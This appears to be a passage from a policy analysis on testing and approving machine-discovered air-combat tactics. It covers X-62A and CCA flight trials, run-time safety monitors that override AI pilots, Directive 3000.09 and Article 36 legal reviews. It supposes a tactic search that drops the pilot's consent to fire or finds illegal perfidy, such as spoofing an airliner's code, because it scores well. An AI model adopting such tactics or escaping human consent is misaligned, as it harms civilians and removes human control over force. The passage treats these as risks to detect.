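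ACE aimed to build pilots' trust as well as to fly dogfights. The safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI at any time, and Kohler reports that they never had to do so during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but he gives no measurements of trust, and the lack of interventions is weak evidence of it. A safety pilot may leave the AI in control because it is flying safely, even while doubting its tactical choices.

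A better measure of trust would compare when pilots take over with when they should. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 10 of 100 cockpit simulator runs. A pilot whose trust is well calibrated takes over only in those 10 runs. A pilot who never takes over trusts the agent too much, and one who takes over in 50 runs trusts it too little.

### A monitor that overrides the agent

Kohler explains that high risk and a lack of independent control had long kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems. A safety pilot can provide independent control, as can run-time assurance, an automatic method in which a simple program checks every command from the agent before the aircraft carries it out. If a command would leave the aircraft unable to recover, the program blocks it and a backup controller takes over.

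For example, a monitor that keeps an aircraft above a minimum height has to know how much height a recovery would use:

L = v·t + v²/2a

Here v is the rate of descent, t is the delay before the aircraft responds, and a is the upward acceleration of the pull-up. An aircraft descending at 200 metres a second that responds after half a second and pulls up at 20 metres per second squared loses 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 metres. If the minimum height is 1,500 metres, the monitor must take over by 2,600 metres, whatever the agent commands.

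The monitor checks only where the next command would take the aircraft, so it does not depend on how the agent's neural network works. Engineers can test the monitor's formula far more thoroughly than a network with thousands of weights, and they can retrain the network overnight without changing the monitor.

In April 2026 the Air Force Test Pilot School tried "enhanced safety rules" with the same purpose on the X-62A, in a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, says the rules prevent autonomous vehicles from going beyond limits set by their users, but he does not explain how they work.

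Such a monitor protects the flight, but a safe flight isn't evidence that the tactic works. For example, an aircraft that circles at 5,000 metres until its fuel runs low will never trigger the height limit or win a fight.

The monitor can also distort the results of a trial. Suppose the left aircraft dives to escape a simulated missile, the monitor pulls it up at the minimum height, and the missile hits. That counts as a loss, although the dive might have worked in a war, when commanders would allow lower flying. Or the monitor might save an aircraft that was about to hit the ground, and the team goes on to win. That win is weak evidence of how the tactic would work in the squadron's aircraft if they have a different monitor or none. Test teams should report how often the monitor took over and give the results of those fights separately.

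An enemy could also exploit the monitor. A pilot who discovers that the uncrewed aircraft never go below 1,500 metres can escape them by flying lower. The simulated aircraft used in the search and the screening should have the same monitor as the real ones, so that a simulated adversary has a chance to find this weakness before a real enemy does.

### Real sensors on the X-62A

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes Have Remy, a project that dealt with differences between simulation and flight. Students at the Test Pilot School chose missile evasion as the task and helped shape the agents' training. The company says training took hours and used billions of simulated missions. Even one billion missions in ten hours would be about 28,000 a second, so each was presumably short and simple. The students then tried the agents in a more detailed F-16 simulator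 and flew them on the X-62A at more than 100 test points.

During the project, the students gave feedback on algorithms that measure how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. The engineers could also recreate in the simulator what they had seen in flight, correct the agent and send an update within hours. Tactics need this kind of check because a record of wins and losses does not show which of the simulator's assumptions are wrong. If the simulator predicts that an aircraft will finish its turn in 12 seconds and the real one takes 15, engineers know which assumption to correct.

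Missile evasion is still a task for one aircraft. Lockheed Martin reports "robust" transfer from simulation to flight but no success rate.

Most earlier X-62A tests relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). In April 2026, an agent in a project called HAVE HEAT used data from a real infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet trainer. The X-62A flew 27 intercepts in eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) adds that integrating the agents with the aircraft and testing them on the ground took three months.

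This settles a doubt left by the AlphaDogfight Trials, where the agents always knew exactly where the opponent was. An infrared sensor detects a target's heat without giving away its own position, but a single sensor does not measure range directly. An agent that can complete an intercept with such data depends less on perfect information.

The sample is small, however. Even if all 27 intercepts succeeded and there were no other attempts, an agent that fails one time in ten would have about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding 27 times in a row. The reports also don't mention whether the T-38 tried to get away. Many tactics require an agent to be able to fly to a good position behind a cooperative target, but an opponent who turns, jams or fires back is a much harder test.

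### VENOM, AIR and fights beyond visual range

There is only one X-62A, so testing a team requires other aircraft. VENOM, a joint programme of the Air Force and DARPA, is converting a group of standard F-16s to fly under AI control. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot in the cockpit can change between human and AI control with a switch.

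DARPA plans to use these aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which is meant to test several agents together and prepare for pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. AIR covers fights beyond visual range, the kind the example team would face. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was managing the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in the confusion of war. DARPA has so far announced flights by a converted F-16 and a plan for tests with several aircraft, but no results from team fights.

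At long range, it is harder for a pilot to judge whether to trust the agent. In a dogfight, the safety pilot can see the other aircraft and will usually know within seconds if the agent has made a mistake. But two formations that are 60 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres a second take 100 seconds to meet. If the left aircraft in the agent's formation turns away when the two are 50 kilometres apart, the pilot may have to wait a minute or more to learn whether the turn was a decoy or an error.

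Deciding who won a trial is also a problem, because nobody fires real missiles at a crewed aircraft, so a computer calculates whether each simulated missile hits. If it uses the same missile model as the search for tactics, it repeats that model's errors even with real aircraft in the air. Test teams therefore need a separate model, based on live firings against target drones.

### The CCA flights of autumn 2026

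The Air Force has begun to pair crewed fighters with its actual collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that crewed fighters flew alongside both types of CCA in the summer of 2026 but did not control them. Before trying control in flight, the manufacturer Anduril tested the connection with the software running in a simulation and then with real hardware in the loop.

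An earlier trial with another drone showed why pilots need to try the controls in flight. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a vice president of General Atomics, which makes the drone, admitted that it is hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. A search for tactics that treats the pilot's orders as instant would not have found this problem. A test in February 2026 replaced the tablet with a different interface.

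In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to one YFQ-44A, which carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Airforce Technology notes that the Air Force did not disclose which ones. The flight showed that the aircraft could receive and act on the orders. Without knowing the tasks, outsiders can't judge whether the pair used a tactic worth teaching.

On 26 October, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation and carried out counter-air tactics beyond visual range. Shield AI did not give the number or type of aircraft, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *FQ-44A Fury*, identifies them as two Anduril FQ-44As and places the flight over the Nevada Test and Training Range. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* quotes Shield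 AI as saying that Hivemind also carried out orders from an F-22 pilot.

These accounts leave unclear whether people wrote the tactics or software learned them. Shield AI (2026) says that Hivemind can "execute collaborative tactics" with other aircraft, which would be true in either case. The tactics the Air Force plans to teach seem to come at least partly from people. The Air Force describes an April 2026 exercise with the YFQ-44A as early experimentation by operators to develop tactics, techniques and procedures. In *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, Stassis (2026) reports that airmen from Creech Air Force Base used the aircraft to build foundational tactics and procedures.

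### The trial that is still missing

None of these flights, as publicly described, tested a machine-discovered team tactic. Such a test would require crews to fly a written tactic that came from a search and compare it with a standard one. The 2023 Iowa flights came closest, but the pilots followed cues from the policy instead of a tactic they had learned.

Such a trial of the decoy could begin in cockpit simulators with eight pilots. If each flew 13 fights with the decoy and 13 with the fighter-led attack, in random order, the resulting 104 fights with each tactic would be about enough to detect the difference between 90 and 75 per cent. The trial would need more pilots if their results varied widely. The organisers would cut the data link at unannounced moments, and people would fly the hostile fighters without knowing which tactic was coming.

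A few flights could then check the assumptions from the cockpit simulator trials. If pilots consent to a shot within four seconds in the simulator but take nine in the air, the engineers should rerun the simulated fights with a nine-second delay before anyone flies the decoy again.

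## Approval: who may put a machine-found tactic into use

Even if crews win more often in trials with the decoy than with the fighter-led attack, a squadron can't teach the decoy until someone with authority approves it. The US Air Force makes that decision through a process designed for ideas from people, and separate rules cover the weapons that carry out a tactic.

### From a proposal form to a tactics manual

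The U.S. Air Force set up its Tactics Development Program to develop, document and disseminate tactics, and published the rules in 2011 as an instruction, AFI 11-260. Air Mobility Command still cited that instruction in January 2020. Two months later, Air Force Special Operations Command cited AFMAN 11-260, a manual with the same number and title that apparently replaced the instruction. The programme also appears in the Department of the Air Force's (2023) manual on weapons and tactics.

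Air Force Space Command laid out the process for space and cyberspace units as a 12-step cycle. The first six steps lead from a problem to a written tactic. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the example team.

| Step | What it would involve for the decoy |
|---|---|
| Identify a deficiency | Crews report that the fighter-led attack puts the pilot at too much risk |
| Submit a proposal | An officer describes the decoy on a standard form |
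| Review the proposal | Specialists check the form and look for similar ideas |
| Tactics Review Board | The board decides whether the decoy is worth developing |
| Develop and validate | A team tests the decoy and corrects the description |
| Document | The tactic goes into the manuals that crews use |

The other six steps are training, exercises, tasking, mission planning, execution and assessment. If the assessment shows that enemies have learned to ignore the bait, this counts as a new deficiency, and the cycle starts again. In a related instruction, Air Force Space Command (2016) changed how its Integrated Validation Teams work and clarified who may approve a proposal.

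A machine's tactic would most naturally enter the cycle at the second step, on a form that an officer submits. The fit is awkward because the cycle starts with a reported problem, and a search may produce a solution to one that nobody has reported. The officer would have to work out what the decoy is for before filling in the form. Someone would also have to cut the search results to a few proposals for the board, since even a panel of experts needs days to review 300.

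The published outline has no separate route for proposals from software. A good argument for this is that a tactic works or fails regardless of who thought of it. But the board needs different evidence for a machine's tactic. When a pilot proposes a decoy, board members can ask what gave the pilot the idea. When a search finds a tactic, they need to know which simulator, score and opponents the search used, and how many candidates it discarded. Without that number, they can't tell how much of a high win rate is luck.

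The Pentagon already has a rule of this kind for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input, a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and each project must record the models, versions and significant datasets it used. The instruction would probably apply to AI-generated code that flies the decoy, but it would not apply to the half-page that tells the pilot when to order it. The Air Force could close that gap by asking for a similar record with every proposal that came from a search.

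### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. The uncrewed aircraft in the example are semi-autonomous because the pilot consents to each shot.

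Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a person must approve every shot, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The requirements on testing and training are more specific:

- Testers must check that the system works in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour.
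- The services must establish TTPs and training for the system, and review them periodically so that operators understand what its autonomy can and can't do.
- They must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and TTPs.

Most autonomous systems also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that the TTPs and training have been shown to allow human judgement and lawful use. Some defensive systems are exempt, as are semi-autonomous systems with no autonomous mode.

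A search can move a tactic from one of the two categories to the other. In the invented results used earlier, the decoy's win rate drops from 90 to 45 per cent if the data link fails just before the shot, because the uncrewed aircraft hold their fire. A search that could change this rule would probably let them shoot. That small edit in the simulator would turn the aircraft into autonomous weapons and could trigger both senior reviews. Screening software should therefore flag any candidate that fires without the pilot's consent, however well it scores.

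The directive also has gaps that matter for mixed teams. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the left aircraft if that aircraft carried no missiles, even though the other aircraft's shot depends on the decoy. When the directive was revised in 2023, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it did not cover the early science and technology phase, which then included the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft. Engineers can therefore choose the score, the simulated enemy and the model of the pilot before anyone has to apply the directive. The directive also doesn't distinguish between TTPs that people wrote and those that software found.

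### When a system changes after testing

Machine-found tactics are likely to change often, as engineers correct the simulator and enemies respond. The directive requires further testing of changes made after the initial operational tests, to confirm that they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers must identify any new "operating states", meaning new values of the variables that describe the system's status. The Pentagon's head of operational testing can order extra tests for each new state. Changes to how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

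These rules suit software with a list of states. The seven-command state machine that the Australian ACE0 researchers evolved has 42 possible transitions, and adding an eighth state would add 14 more, which engineers could test one at a time. A neural network has no such list, and retraining it overnight can change what it does in any situation, so engineers would have to run the old and new versions through thousands of recorded situations and look for differences.

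An autonomous system needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. No numerical threshold defines "substantially". Presumably the approval would still cover moving the decoy's turn from 50 to 45 kilometres, but not using the same aircraft against ground radars near a city. A change that lets the enemy exploit the tactic may be harder to classify, because the software might differ by only a few weights.

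Commanders must also use these weapons in line with their testing, operator training and TTPs, so a commander can't assume that approval of an aircraft covers a tactic that a search finds a year later.

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in AGORA, covers notification of such waivers, which suggests that Congress wants to know how often the department uses them.

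### The revision ordered in 2026

The January 2023 version of the policy was still the latest in March, when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it. On 5 June, in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). No new version appears to have been announced by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

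Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's proposal to extend the directive to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, including operational planning. This proposal comes closest to a rule for software that proposes tactics. It would clearly affect an engine that advises a commander during a battle, but it is less clear whether it would cover a search for tactics that ran in a laboratory a year earlier.

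Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that ordinary planning has built-in checks because many people with different expertise take part, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached a decision. Bill Bender, a retired general, agreed that Congress should oversee such tools but warned that controls could lead to missed opportunities, and that it would be hard to loosen those limits quickly enough as the tools improve.

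### Does a new tactic need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether using a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Weapons and means are equipment, and lawyers usually understand a method as a way of using equipment. The treaty doesn't define "method" or specify how different a method has to be to count as new.

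The wording is the most direct argument for reviewing machine-found tactics, since "method" would add little if the duty covered only equipment. A lawful weapon can also be part of an unlawful tactic. The decoy in the example is a ruse, which the law of war permits. But if the simulated enemy never fires at airliners, a search could find that the left aircraft survives longer when it transmits an airliner's identification code, which lets the right aircraft get close enough to shoot. Killing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian is perfidy, which the same treaty bans. A review of the equipment would miss the problem because neither the aircraft nor the missile would have changed. A pilot would probably recognise the trick as illegal, but the software would only measure how well it scored.

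The argument against reviewing tactics under Article 36 is mainly practical. Units adjust their tactics all the time, and lawyers couldn't review every change in the distance at which an aircraft turns. Most published discussion of Article 36 concerns weapons, and commanders already have legal advisers and rules of engagement to guide how they use weapons. Many machine-found tactics will also be old ideas, which don't become new methods when software rediscovers them. Pilots have used decoys for decades, for example.

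Both arguments support sorting tactics by what they do. A lawyer should examine a tactic that changes who selects the target, uses a protected sign or signal, or puts civilians at greater risk. A change in timing can usually be approved without a lawyer. Using a machine to find tactics is a reason to make this check routine, because a search can produce combinations of actions that no person has considered, and so no lawyer has been asked about.

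The United Kingdom, Australia and China have all joined the Protocol, but their practices differ. In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out the reviews, which puts them close to the people who write joint doctrine. Australia has told other governments that its legal review is one part of a system of control that also includes design, testing, training, rules of engagement and evaluation after use. That approach suits tactics better than a single review at purchase, because a new tactic may appear long after the aircraft is bought. China has published little about how it conducts reviews. The British and Australian procedures don't settle how much a tactic must change before it needs a new review.

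The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own directives. Under Directive 3000.09, lawyers must review the intended acquisition, procurement or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. A new tactic for an unchanged aircraft is none of these. If engineers have to alter the aircraft's software so that it can fly the tactic, that may count as a modification. The same decoy could therefore get a legal review only when software flies it instead of a pilot.

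### Speed and testing in the January 2026 strategy

In January 2026, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy that treats faster adoption as urgent. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Swarm Forge, is meant to pair elite units with technology developers to find "novel ways of fighting" with AI and against enemies who have it, test them, and spread the ones that work. Another, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up simulation and connect it more closely to development and operations. Together, the two projects would cover most of the steps from finding a tactic to using it, with Ender's Foundry providing simulated fights and Swarm Forge running trials with crews.

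The strategy also calls for more use of AI in TTP development. Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to appoint someone to develop AI tools alongside ways of fighting. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomy may have their funding adjusted. The strategy gives instructions and aims but contains no results from either project.

Testing and certification appear in a list of "blockers" to eliminate, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in statute. Directive 3000.09 and most of the tactics process are department rules, so the board could in principle waive them, although the directive reserves waivers of its senior reviews for the deputy secretary. The Senate committee's defence bill would, according to Liang, write the existing review process into law, and the board could not then waive it.

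A later memo uses stronger language about delay, but only for systems that defend against drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that approval authorities for those systems must "treat delays as an operational risk". ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

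The case for speed is strong when the enemy is also learning. Suppose a new tactic has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, in which case it raises the win rate from 75 to 90 per cent. Otherwise it is a simulator artefact and lowers the rate to 45 per cent. The enemy will have a counter to it in 12 months. If crews use the tactic at once, the average gain in percentage points is

0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 30 = 6

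or 72 point-months over the year. If testing catches nine artefacts in ten, the average gain rises to 11.4 points, but for fewer months. Three months of testing leaves nine months of use, worth about 103 point-months. Six months of testing leaves six, worth about 68. In this case, testing is worthwhile if it takes less than about 5.7 months.

If crews would notice a bad tactic and drop it within a month, however, immediate use is worth 138 point-months, more than testing for three months first. But to tell a win rate of 45 per cent from 75, crews would need about 18 fights, and they would lose about ten of them. In peacetime they have no such fights to learn from, and a delay does less harm because nobody is using the old tactic in combat either.

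In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a rapid update of Directive 3000.09 could put US and allied forces at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would reduce that risk if it compressed testing or limited human judgement over force. The capacity to test may also shrink. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, while the Senate bill would make that office responsible for checking these systems. If both happen, the office will either take longer or test less.

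The counter-drone memo offers a useful compromise by allowing interim or time-limited approvals when testing points to a low or manageable risk. An air force could approve the decoy for cockpit simulators first, then for exercises, and only later for combat, with an expiry date on each approval. Crews could then practise while testing continued. Copying the rule that only a refusal needs a written explanation would be a mistake, because reviewers already tend to choose whichever answer takes less work.

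### Autonomous Warfare Command and the ownership of tactics

Under Directive 3000.09, each service develops TTPs for its own autonomous weapons, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff develops those that several services share. A new headquarters may complicate this division of responsibility. In June 2026, a Senate committee proposed a command for robotic warfare under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). On 30 September, Hegseth announced his own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

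The two plans differ on tactics. The Senate's command would be responsible for doctrine development and joint training, which would make it a natural owner of tactics for uncrewed vehicles. Judging by the memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon's approved mission for Hegseth's command concentrates on building and sustaining affordable uncrewed forces. That mission mentions adaptation but not who writes or approves tactics.

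The command is meant to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Its planners were to talk to Congress by the end of 2026 about purchasing powers and other powers like those of a military service. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that support in Congress is uncertain.

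Mixed teams would be the hardest case for such a command. In the decoy tactic, the fighter pilot belongs to the Air Force, while the new command might be responsible for the two uncrewed aircraft. If the Air Force owned the pilot's half of the tactic and the command owned the other half, either could change its part without retesting the whole. A new rule for what all US drones do when they lose their link could make the decoy useless without the fighter squadron's approval. One organisation should own the complete tactic and approve any change to either half. For now the Air Force is the more suitable owner, because its experimental unit has the crews and aircraft to test the tactic.

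### Tactics that change during an operation

The approval process depends on a tactic staying the same long enough for people to review it. DARPA's DISCORD programme is meant to revise tactics from live data, so an approval that took weeks would come too late. An air force could approve each tactic separately, a family of tactics within fixed limits, or the software that generates the tactics.

| What the authority approves | What people check beforehand | What stays unchecked | Who should answer for an error |
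|---|---|---|---|
| Each tactic | The text and the trial results | How the enemy will respond once it has seen the tactic | The authority that approved the text, and the commander who chose to use it |
| A bounded family | The limits and a sample of variants | Most combinations inside the limits | The authority that set the limits, and the commander who stayed within them or didn't |
| The generator | The software and a sample of its past output | Every new tactic, except for whatever the commander can check at the time | The authority that certified the generator, and the commander who accepted its proposal |

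Separate approval is the safest choice when there is time for it. If an engine produced 20 tactics a day and three reviewers each spent an hour on every tactic, the reviews would take 60 hours a day, the full-time work of about eight people. Some of the tactics would be out of date before the reviewers finished.

For a bounded family, the authority might let the left aircraft turn away 45 to 55 kilometres from the enemy, by 90 to 150 degrees, while the right aircraft climbs one to three kilometres. In steps of one kilometre, five degrees and 100 metres, that makes 11 × 13 × 21 = 3,003 variants. If engineers test 300 of them at random and find no serious fault, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the variants are faulty, which could still mean as many as 30. An enemy who learned how the software picks a variant could try to provoke a faulty one, so the engineers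 should also run an adversary that searches for faulty variants.

Even so, this is the most practical option for a team with a pilot. The pilot can learn that the left aircraft will turn away at about 50 kilometres and practise with the extremes of the allowed range. A monitor on the aircraft can block any command outside the limits, and Directive 3000.09 already calls for a check on whether a changed system still falls within the scope of an earlier approval. A family that also let the two uncrewed aircraft swap roles without warning would be too wide, because the pilot could no longer predict which was the bait.

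Approving the generator is much riskier. Suppose reviewers examine 300 of its past tactics and find none that are dangerous. The true rate could still be close to 1 per cent, which at 20 tactics a day would mean a dangerous one about every five days. The figure also holds only for conditions like those in the sample. If the simulator is updated or the enemy starts using a new missile, the reviewers would have to examine a new sample.

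It is also hard to reconcile with the present directive, under which the services must certify that operators have been trained in a weapon's TTPs. Nobody can train a pilot in a tactic that doesn't exist yet. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. If it did, a generator connected to that software might need its own weapon review. That would make the generator easier to regulate, but it would not help a commander judge the tactic on the screen.

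An air force could combine the last two options. The generator could choose freely within an approved family of tactics and send any idea outside it to reviewers, who might approve it for the next day or the next month. The team would respond more slowly to a real surprise, but crews would never meet an untested idea in combat.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when several people have each approved a part. Suppose an engine changes the decoy's route, the right aircraft approaches from an unexpected side, and the pilot consents to a shot that hits a friendly aircraft. The pilot had three seconds to decide, the commander accepted a route with a high predicted win rate, and the certifying office never saw that route. Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, but it gives no method for dividing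 the blame when each of them relied on the others. The pilot's role could also shrink. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisages systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", although a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

An air force should therefore name one person, before the operation, who is accountable for the limits within which the software may change a tactic. That person needs the power to switch the adaptation off and enough information to know when to do it. Investigators will need a record of which version of the generator was running, what data it received, which alternatives it ranked lower and what the pilot's display showed. Liang reports that the Senate bill would require some of this, including records of targeting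 data and logic and a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
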